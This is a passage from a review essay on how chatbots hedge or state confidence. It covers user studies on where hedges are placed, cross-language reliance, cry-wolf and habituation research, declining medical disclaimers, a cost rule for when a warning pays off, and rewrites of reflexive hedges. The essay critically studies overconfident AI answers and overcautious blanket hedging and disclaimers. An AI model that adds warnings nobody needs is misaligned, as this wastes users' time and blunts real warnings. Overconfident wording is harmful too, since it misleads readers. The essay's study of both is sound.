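| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. When hedges were placed on real errors, people's acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points compared with the description alone, while their acceptance of right moves fell by only 5. They did about as well as people who could see the board.

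Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made it sound just as unsure, but they mostly reduced people's trust in right moves. People accepted the right moves that carried these hedges 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without hedges. This happened because the model's uncertainty barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 were wrong, or 69%, compared with the 64% expected by chance.

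The gap between 37% and 10%, the last two figures in the "difference" column for hedged messages, is strong evidence that placement matters more than tone. It is less clear whether the model's own hedges were worse than no hedges, because the drop from 22% to 10% could be due to chance. People were also judging recordings, so they couldn't ask which piece the AI meant, as a partner in a live game could.

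The precise description expressed no doubt, but it cut people's acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% because they could compare it with what they had asked for. A chatbot can do something similar by naming a figure's source, such as Paraguay's 2022 census.

### Uncertainty for a word, a step or a whole answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, separate scores for its reasoning steps, or coloured highlights on individual words.

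People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73.0% against 67.4%), but it wasn't clear that the extra agreement was mainly with correct answers. Scores for reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but they led people to check less. People who saw these scores clicked at least one link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no scores, and did fewer web searches. They were also less confident in their final answers.

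Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%, with no reliable difference between the groups. Participants may have treated a detailed display as enough of a check. One participant who saw scores for each step explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information.

These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays differed in other ways. The overall score was a bar, the steps appeared in a diagram, and the word highlights came from token probabilities, which can reflect doubt about phrasing as well as facts. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and format. That is reasonable for a product, but it makes it harder to tell what caused the results. They also didn't select for accurate uncertainty estimates, so their study, like the puzzle experiment, is a warning about displaying a weak signal. More reliable estimates might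 have had better effects.

### Differences between languages

The same level of hedging can have different effects in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the trivia task with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers compared the same person's choices in two languages.

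People relied on hedged answers about as often in French and German as in English, but more often in Japanese. Japanese speakers hedge often, partly to avoid sounding too assertive, so a Japanese "I think" may be weaker evidence of doubt. Models also hedge more in Japanese. When prompted to express certainty, GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers, while most of its English answers had moderate or strong ones. A developer who counted hedges might conclude that the Japanese version was more cautious, even though its readers gave the hedges less weight.

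Frequent politeness can't be the whole explanation, because people also relied more on strongly worded answers in Japanese. To estimate the resulting risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers were wrong:

| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
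| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

By this measure the risk is about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The estimate combines reliance on trivia answers with error rates on academic questions, and it covers only strongly worded answers, so it isn't the overall chance of being misled. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may make fewer errors, but the differences in how people read the wording are more likely to last.

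Terranova and colleagues also found differences among readers of seven languages. Japanese readers gave the lowest values to high-certainty phrases, and Italian and Hindi readers gave the highest values to the phrases meant to express the least certainty. Since GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases in each language, some of these differences could come from its choice of words.

The two findings about Japanese can both be true because the studies asked different questions. People saw less certainty in strong wording when Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the model seemed, but relied on it more when Rathi and colleagues asked whether they would use the answer. Someone can notice that an answer sounds only fairly sure and still decide that it is good enough to use. A hedge that works in English therefore needs testing with readers in each new language, and the test should include what they do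 as well as how they rate the phrase.

### The preference for confident answers

A developer might object that users like confident answers and will leave a chatbot that keeps expressing doubt, and some evidence supports this. First-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the medical search engine from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant called it "very non-committal". In the screenshot experiment, people rated answers marked high-confidence as slightly more accurate. People who rate answers for AI training also tend to prefer text without hedges.

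Users say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, as did 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. The figure fell below half only for role-play and games, at 42%. But stated preferences are weak evidence of what people will use. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways these respondents checked its answers.

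Confident wording also damages trust when the answer turns out to be wrong. The interviewees found a right answer marked as low-confidence confusing but acceptable, while they considered a wrong answer marked as high-confidence a serious failure. One said he would probably stop using AI after such an error. In the experiment, after people learned the truth, trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a penalty for raising expectations. But people who saw high confidence probably started with more trust, so the larger drop doesn't prove that they ended up with less.

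The most confident tone is not always the most persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident ones also moved people towards the AI's view but were less likely to make them switch sides. Wu and colleagues cite related work by Xu and colleagues, who found that well-judged expressions of uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than very unsure or overconfident ones. A moderate hedge can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

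Even when users prefer confident answers, that preference can hurt their accuracy. In the medical experiment, people who saw no hedges were more willing to use the AI than those who saw first-person hedges, but they answered fewer questions correctly.

Much of the conflict may come from hedging whole answers. In that experiment, "I'm not sure, but it seems…" replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers, so the doubt covered everything that followed. A chatbot could instead hedge a single date or figure, as in the selective answer about Paraguay, and state the rest directly. One interviewee similarly suggested that the chatbot bold whatever the reader should fact-check.

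The evidence for this solution is promising but indirect. In the puzzle experiment, hedges placed only on errors barely reduced people's acceptance of right moves, but each hedge applied to a whole move. In the medical study, highlighting single words did not improve accuracy, although the study used a poor signal and colours instead of sentences. Warren and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier work on highlighting. In one study it made answers easier to check and increased trust, while in another it reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more right ones.

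A fairer test would repeat the medical experiment with a third kind of hedge, attached only to the claim most likely to be wrong. It would use an AI about as accurate as current chatbots and measure both participants' accuracy and their willingness to use the system.

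## Why too many hedges weaken warnings

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A selective version of the system hedges 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A cautious version hedges 95 of the wrong answers and 810 of the right ones. The cautious version puts a warning on 35 more errors, but each warning is worth much less:

| | Selective | Cautious |
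|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 150 | 905 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 40% | 10.5% |
| Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Errors without a hedge | 40 | 5 |
| Hedged answers to check for each error found | 2.5 | 9.5 |

A reader who ignored the wording would expect 10% of the answers to be wrong. A hedge from the selective version raises that expected error rate to 40%, while one from the cautious version raises it only to 10.5%. If the cautious version hedges everything the selective one does, it adds 755 hedges, and only 35 of those (4.6%) fall on errors. The extra hedges go mostly to answers that were safer than average and make them look the same as the risky ones.

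Checking takes time, so a sensible reader checks an answer only when an error is likely enough or serious enough. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches any error, while an unnoticed error wastes five minutes. Checking then saves time only when the chance of an error is above 20%. With the selective version, the reader should check the 150 hedged answers and accept the rest, which means spending 150 minutes on checks and losing 200 minutes to unnoticed errors. With the cautious version, even the hedged answers have an error rate well below 20%, so the reader should check nothing and will lose 500 minutes to errors, the same as if the system never hedged.

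When the stakes are higher, the reader checks more answers, but the cautious version's hedges don't become much more useful. If an unnoticed error wasted 100 minutes, the reader should check all 1,000 answers from either version, hedged or not. The cautious version's hedges affect the decision only if checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate between 5.3% and 10.5%. For the selective version, that range is 4.7% to 40%.

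Few people calculate like this. In laboratory studies, people often respond to alarms roughly as often as the alarms turn out to be true, a habit called *probability matching*. A reader with this habit would check 60 (40%) of the selective version's hedged answers and find about 24 errors. The same reader would check about 95 of the cautious version's hedged answers and find only 10 errors.

### Learned distrust and habituation

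Readers can stop responding to hedges because they have learned from experience that hedges mean little, which psychologists call the *cry wolf effect*. They can also stop noticing a signal because they see it so often, even when it is accurate. This is called habituation. Lambropoulos, Yousefvand and Mandayam (2021) describe both problems in *Tale of Seven Alerts*, in their review of research on emergency phone alerts. After many false alarms, people may read a new alert and disbelieve it, while habituated people may dismiss it unread.

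Readers learn to distrust hedges only if they find out that the hedged claims were right, whereas habituation requires no feedback. Chatbot users often never find out, unless the hedge is on something they already know, such as the capital of Australia. They can then see immediately that the doubt was unnecessary. Hedges on familiar facts may therefore cause a disproportionate share of this distrust, although this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

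Distrust and habituation also need different remedies. Putting hedges on the right claims would address distrust, but it would reduce habituation only if it also made hedges rarer. Varying the wording might keep people's attention for longer, but it wouldn't make uninformative hedges more informative.

Whether a hedge on a correct claim is a false alarm depends on how the reader interprets it. Sixty percent of the selective version's hedged answers are right, so a reader who takes a hedge to mean "this is wrong" will count 90 false alarms. If the reader takes it to mean "check this" instead, they will find two errors in every five checks and probably keep checking.

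### False alarms about shocks, ice and tornadoes

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the classic case for the cry wolf effect in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned people that they were about to receive a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. According to the Nautilus article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. In one version, people had three minutes to protect themselves and received three warnings during that time. Most of those who acted did so right after the first warning. These experiments isolate the effect well, but people reading a chatbot's answer can also draw on other information, such as the answer's content and their own knowledge.

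*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) came closer to measuring how the rate of false alarms affects decisions. In its experiment, students decided whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast, and most also had advice from a decision aid. The aid recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students with the aid also saw the chance of freezing.

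| Aid recommends salt at | Nights with a recommendation | False alarms | Average expected cost per night, advice only | Same, with the chance of freezing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Overall, the students who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions, though their aid also gave worse advice than the aid with a 20% threshold. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% cut false alarms from 64% to 60% but did not reliably change the students' trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice.

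Showing the chance of freezing helped more. At the 20% threshold, it cut the average cost by $59 a night, almost half the gap between the students' results and the $920 they could have achieved by always following the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn suggest adding these probabilities to public weather warnings. Stating the probability may also make false alarms easier to accept, since someone told of a 30% chance of freezing has less reason to feel misled when the night stays mild.

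The experiment is a weak test of what happens when false alarms become much more common, because their rate ranged only from 53% to 68%. If a hedge on a right answer counts as a false alarm, the rate is 60% for the selective version and 89.5% for the cautious one.

Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Simmons and Sutter estimated in 2009 that tornadoes caused 12% to 29% more deaths in areas where the share of tornado warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time. But in a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, described by Nautilus, residents of areas with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. They were also very bad at estimating how often the warnings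 were false, so they may never have learned to distrust them.

*Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) reviewed research on "warning fatigue" for Australia's bushfire services and found that the term had no agreed definition or measure. Some researchers called the effect a myth but, in the same paper, described people becoming complacent after repeated warnings.

Differences in stakes could explain some of the disagreement. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but sheltering takes little time and a tornado can kill, so even a warning that is usually wrong deserves a response. The same is true of a hedge about a drug dose. Most chatbot answers involve smaller risks, so readers have much less reason to tolerate unnecessary warnings.

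Too few warnings can also cause distrust. In an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, also described by Nautilus, people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when the forecast predicted a safe season, because they had stopped trusting it. A chatbot that states too many errors without hedging could similarly lead readers to check its unhedged statements.

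### Security warnings and drug alerts

Computer security offers clearer evidence of habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw the same warnings repeatedly over five working days. Participants' attention declined during each day and partly recovered overnight. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline.

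The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the drop was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. A chatbot could similarly vary its hedges, but swapping "probably" for "likely" is a much subtler change than a new colour or layout, and readers might mistake the new word for a different level of confidence.

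Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug allergies, interactions and doses. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. One would expect high override rates if most alerts are irrelevant to the patient. But these rates don't prove habituation, because a doctor may have good reason to prescribe the drug anyway.

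Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, although simple habituation would predict that it would. The number of reminders and their repetition seem to have mattered more than how long the clinicians had been seeing them. If hedges work the same way, a useful "probably" could lose much of its effect in an answer full of other hedges.

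### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

People can learn to use a badly calibrated signal as long as it varies with the truth. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence in that judgement. Participants had to say whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 rounds, participants found out whether their answer was correct.

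The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

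People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's errors in the first ten rounds, but only 19% in the last ten. People working with the underconfident AI also improved, and ended up about as accurate as those working with the overconfident one.

The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still at most 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% of people in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn the pattern mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, while those who succeeded learned to trust it more when it sounded less sure.

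Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple equation:

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much *c* affects *v*. In the model, people adjust *b* and *w* after each result. Someone facing an overconfident AI can lower *b*, and someone facing the reversed pattern can make *w* negative.

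If the AI always states the same confidence, *c* never changes, so at any given moment the equation gives the same *v* for every answer. People can still learn how often the AI is right overall, but not which answers to doubt. A reversed signal can therefore be more useful than a constant one. These conclusions follow from the equation, but Li and Steyvers didn't test constant confidence.

The cautious system comes close to this limit. Its hedged answers are wrong 10.5% of the time and its unhedged ones 5.3%, a difference a reader would struggle to notice. The reader would need to know the outcomes of about 900 answers for the gap to be twice its standard error, a common rough test, compared with about 50 for the selective system.

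Real chatbot users would probably learn more slowly than the people in this experiment. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that someone who used that confidence perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time. Most confidence signals from language models are much weaker, and users rarely get immediate feedback.

### General warnings that AI makes mistakes

The disclaimer under a chat window is the extreme case of a constant warning. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 medical students. For each of three deliberately ambiguous cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

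Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. These results don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, since they are consistent with the warning roughly halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. The students were also already sceptical, giving the advice about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments, so a warning had little room to make them warier. A warning might have more effect on people who trust chatbots too readily.

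Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this trial and 17 other studies of how people handle AI errors. They concluded that general warnings were among the easiest measures to introduce but had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not make specific pieces of AI misinformation less influential.

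In another study from the review, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. Overreliance fell in at least some cases when the advice carried a permanent disclaimer, had its uncertain words highlighted, or left the answer implicit. But none of these changes generally made people better at choosing when to rely on the model, and some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

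More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues helped people catch an AI system's errors in three tasks by describing the kinds of cases in which it tended to fail. Like a selective hedge, such a description directs attention to a small set of risky answers. Blanchard and colleagues caution that few studies have examined this approach so far.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) attributes the failure of AI disclaimers to habituation and to people reading them as a sign of honesty, but the evidence is weak. In the exploratory study, 52 people rated short passages of advice, each with a small, bold or banner disclaimer or none, and the study found no significant effect of placement. On a five-point scale, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so apparently many of them reported being influenced by a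 warning they hadn't seen. Each person rated about ten passages in one sitting, and the study didn't measure whether their responses changed with repetition.

No long-term study appears to have shown that frequent hedging by chatbots weakens people's response to later hedges. Blanchard and colleagues note that even field studies of how people respond to chatbot errors are rare. By their classification, only two of the 18 studies they reviewed examined whether people became sceptical of an answer in the first place. The single-session experiments on reliance described earlier are too short to settle the question. When Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, for instance, people checked more and answered more accurately, but they saw only eight questions, and the same hedges might have less effect after months of use.

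The case against excessive hedging therefore rests on the arithmetic and on research into other kinds of warnings. The arithmetic alone shows that the cautious system's hedges carry little information, but it is still unknown how quickly real users would learn to ignore them.

### Medical cautions and urgency

Chatbots have largely stopped adding disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" to medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 500 medical questions, three times each, for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is less certain than the decline.

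Even when these disclaimers were common, they were a poor guide to danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four they list for that year, included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which would put the average for the four at around 10%.

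One recommendation is to include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the case. Some people may need reminding that a chatbot isn't a doctor, but the disclaimer could help them decide which answers to check only if it varies with the case.

Some models already give stronger cautions for more urgent medical queries. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found this pattern in all four models tested: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model answered 227 real patient queries. A doctor and a psychologist rated how urgent each query was, and GPT-4o rated the strongest caution in each of the 908 answers, on a scale from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional.

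The models were quite selective with their strongest cautions. They gave urgent referrals in 213 answers, and only 15 of those (7%) were for low-urgency queries, which made up 34% of the total. They were far less selective in advising people to see a doctor. Altogether, 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional, either outright or if symptoms persisted or got worse. Reis's figures imply that at least 57% of the answers to low-urgency queries told the person outright to see a doctor, although the raters considered self-care or a delayed visit sufficient. A patient could therefore learn very little from being told to see a doctor, but more from being told to go to the emergency department immediately.

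The 97% and the 0.97% don't contradict each other, because Reis counted advice to see a doctor, while Sharma and colleagues deliberately left it out and counted only statements about the model's own limits. Models may have dropped "I'm not a doctor" but kept saying "see a doctor".

Disclaimer rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, chatbots included disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues found rates of 1% to 2% for late-2024 versions of the same model on chest X-rays and skin images. The decline they report may therefore not hold for every kind of medical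 question, and newer models could behave differently.

Urgency is also different from unreliability, since a model can be right that crushing chest pain needs an ambulance and wrong about a harmless rash. Reis didn't assess whether the medical advice was accurate, so the study can't show whether stronger cautions came with worse answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* looked for such a link in ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

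## Qualifiers on settled and contested claims

A system that hedges selectively needs a rule for choosing which claims to qualify. The rule has to account for the consequences of an error as well as its probability, because a 3% chance of error matters far more in a drug dose than in a film's release date. The system also has to distinguish questions that are unsettled from questions the model may simply get wrong, because the two need different wording.

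### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose a claim is wrong with probability *p*. If it is wrong, a warning saves the reader *L*. If it is right, the warning costs the reader *c*, mostly in time spent checking. The average gain from warning is

gain = *pL* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

The reader in the previous section could check an answer in one minute and lost five minutes to each error they missed. A warning therefore saves that reader four minutes when the answer is wrong and wastes one minute when it is right. With *L* = 4 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/5, so the system should warn when the chance of error is above 20%. If a missed error wastes 100 minutes, *L* is 99 and the threshold drops to 1%.

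A claim with a 3% chance of error falls between those thresholds. On average, warning about it loses 0.85 minutes when the stakes are low and saves 2 minutes when they are high, even though 97 out of 100 such warnings turn out to be unneeded.

The time lost to an unneeded warning, *c*, should also include the effect of drawing attention away from later warnings. If an unneeded warning makes the reader 2 percentage points less likely to heed a later one that would save 50 minutes, it adds another minute to *c*. The threshold then rises from 20% to 33% in the low-stakes case, but only from 1% to 2% in the high-stakes case. Lost attention is therefore a strong reason not to hedge everyday facts, but a weak reason not to warn about doses. The 2-point figure is invented, because nobody has measured this effect for chatbots.

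Better wording can lower the threshold. A warning that specifies exactly what to check might cut the check from one minute to half a minute, which makes *c* 0.5 and *L* 4.5 and halves the threshold to 10%. A vague warning that leads to a two-minute search raises the threshold to 40%. If the reader can't check the claim or change course, *L* is zero and no warning is worth giving.

The rule is hard to apply at very low thresholds. To use a 1% threshold, a system must distinguish a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance, and even the best of the text-only methods compared earlier had an average calibration error of 9 percentage points. For dangerous topics, a developer may have to set the policy by type of claim instead, using records of past errors. But readers would soon treat a warning on every dose as a disclaimer. If the system can look up the dose, it should do so and name the source,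 which reduces *p* and the need for a warning.

### Doubt in the model and disagreement in the world

The probability in the rule applies to the claim as worded. "The war of 1864–1870 killed more than half of Paraguay's population" has a substantial chance of being wrong, but "Historians disagree about how many people died" has almost no chance of being wrong, so a model should state it plainly. Writing "Historians may disagree" is a reflexive hedge that leaves the reader unsure whether there is a dispute at all.

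Confidence signals can give no sign of a dispute. If most of a model's training text favours one side, the model may give that side's answer every time, even if half the specialists reject it. Detecting the dispute requires a separate check, such as whether recent reviews of the subject agree.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, uses the linguist Ken Hyland's distinction between how well the evidence supports a claim, how strongly its authors word it and how widely other researchers accept it. A boldly worded claim in a new paper may have little evidence behind it and no acceptance yet. A finding can also have strong evidence and near-universal acceptance among specialists while the public still argues about it.

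These differences produce four common situations, each with its own suitable wording:

| Situation | What is uncertain | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Settled finding, disputed mainly in public | Very little | State the finding and the main evidence |
| Thin evidence | Whether the result would hold up | Say how much evidence there is |
| Experts disagree about the evidence | Which explanation is right | Name the positions and what divides them |
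| People disagree about values | How much weight to give each concern | Separate the facts from the value judgement |

Limited evidence is easy to confuse with disagreement among experts. When only one small trial exists, experts may all agree that nobody knows the answer, and it would then be wrong to describe them as divided.

Many political questions involve disputes about both evidence and values. OpenAI gives an example of a good answer to whether governments should raise taxes on the wealthy. The answer attributes the claim that higher taxes discourage investment to "opponents", just as it attributes a view of fairness to "some proponents". But economists can measure the effect on investment, at least roughly, while no study can determine what is fair. A better answer would give the estimates, show how far they differ, and then explain the disagreement about fairness.

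### Four answers rewritten

A useful qualifier names what is uncertain, why it is uncertain, and what would change the answer. Reflexive hedges usually do none of these. The difference is clearest with the same question answered both ways, starting with whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. A reflexive answer might be:

> The relationship between vaccines and autism is a complex and sensitive topic. Most research suggests that the MMR vaccine probably doesn't cause autism, but some people have concerns, so it's best to talk to your doctor.

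A parent could reasonably conclude from this that the risk is small but real. This version is more accurate:

> No. Studies covering more than a million children have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The idea spread after a 1998 paper, which the journal retracted in 2010.

The claim has no qualifier because it doesn't need one. The history explains why the reader may have heard otherwise, without presenting the retracted paper as one side of a debate.

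For thin evidence, imagine a herbal extract that researchers have tested only once as a sleep aid, on 40 people. The reflexive answer is:

> Some research suggests that this extract may potentially help with sleep, although individual results can vary.

"Some research" could mean one trial or fifty, and "individual results can vary" is true of every treatment. The rewrite gives the reader something to judge:

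> Nobody knows yet. In the only trial, which had 40 participants and lasted four weeks, people who took the extract fell asleep about ten minutes sooner than those who took a placebo. With so few people, that could be chance. A larger trial with the same result would be much more convincing.

The next question, why mammoths and many other large animals died out around the end of the last ice age, is a live dispute among experts. A model might write:

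> This is a complex question with many possible factors. It may have been climate change, human hunting or a combination, and more research is needed.

The hedge "may have been" makes it sound as if the model is guessing. In fact it can describe the disagreement with confidence:

> Researchers disagree about whether hunting or a changing climate was the main cause. Those who blame hunting point out that many species had survived earlier warm periods and disappeared after people arrived. Those who blame the climate point out that archaeologists have found few signs of people killing most of these species. More precise dates for the last animals and the first people in each region would help settle the question.

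The moral question is whether it is wrong to eat meat. The reflexive answer could go under almost any moral question:

> There are many perspectives on this issue, and ultimately it's a personal decision.

The rewrite locates the disagreement:

> It depends mostly on how much weight you give to animals' interests, and thoughtful people disagree about that. There is much less doubt that pigs, cows and chickens can suffer, or that many of them live in crowded industrial farms. If their suffering matters a lot to you, that is a strong reason not to buy meat from those farms. It is a weaker objection to meat from animals that lived well, unless you also think killing them is wrong.

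New evidence would probably change few people's answers here, but a different view of animals' interests would change more of them, so the reader can see which premise to examine.

Most of the rewrites are longer than the originals, which is a drawback because length alone can raise readers' confidence, and someone who asked in passing may not want a paragraph. For a casual question, "Experts disagree about whether it was hunting or climate" is enough.

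### False balance

The first reflexive answer about vaccines contains *false balance*, which means presenting a settled question as a debate between two comparable sides. Science communication researchers have long warned that this makes the public less aware of scientific consensus. A program that counts hedges would miss the false balance in "Supporters say the vaccine is safe, while critics say it isn't," because the sentence reports what each group says without any hedging words.

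*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how several models respond when a user sounds sceptical of science, and found that false balance was not the main way they failed. This was unexpected, because false balance lets a model avoid contradicting the user.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for a yes or no with a brief explanation, and also found little balancing. The share of balanced answers ranged from 0 to 0.11 across topics, with most values at zero. This is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because the models were mostly following the prompt. The exceptions, abortion and LGBT rights, are more informative, because models tended to avoid a direct answer on them despite the instruction. The paper suggests that developers may have hard-coded this, but it could equally come from ordinary training on contentious topics. A balanced answer is also often right when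 the question depends on values.

These two studies show little sign that current models routinely treat settled science as an open debate. A developer who tries to correct false balance by training a model to be more assertive about every claim might solve a minor problem while making weak evidence sound stronger.

### Thin evidence that sounds strong

A model can report its source accurately and still overstate a finding, because the source may overstate it too. Publishers often keep full articles behind paywalls, so a model may know a study only from its abstract, and authors tend to put their caveats elsewhere in the article.

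Thelwall measured the difference in 14,149 articles from eight journals. An open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, read each full article and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated the main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The abstract had the strongest wording in some journals, including the health and chemistry ones, and the conclusion did in others. Most of the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

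Thelwall infers that a model that relies on abstracts may pass on too much confidence. The study makes that plausible but doesn't test it. GPT-OSS had the whole article when it rated the abstract, and nobody checked how a chatbot would word the findings. All the journals also came from one publisher, MDPI. Strong wording in an abstract isn't necessarily overstatement, since some results deserve it and there isn't room for every minor caveat.

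*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers with the evidence for them. Eight language models found the supporting passages in the rest of each paper and scored how far each claim went beyond them, from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). When the models scored the claims again after reading each paper's peer reviews, the scores rose by 0.028 on average. Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

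James and colleagues say such claims are rarely false but often stronger than the evidence warrants, for example because the authors generalise from a few experiments. This kind of error is hard to catch with a confidence signal, because a model may repeat an abstract's claim every time it is asked and be right that the paper makes it. To assess whether the paper has shown the claim, the model needs the methods and results.

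A system that has only the abstract can still report the details in it. "A trial of 40 people found…" is far more informative than "Research shows…" and usually takes no extra reading. The system can also attribute the conclusion to the study instead of stating it as a fact.

### Hedges that soften a disagreement

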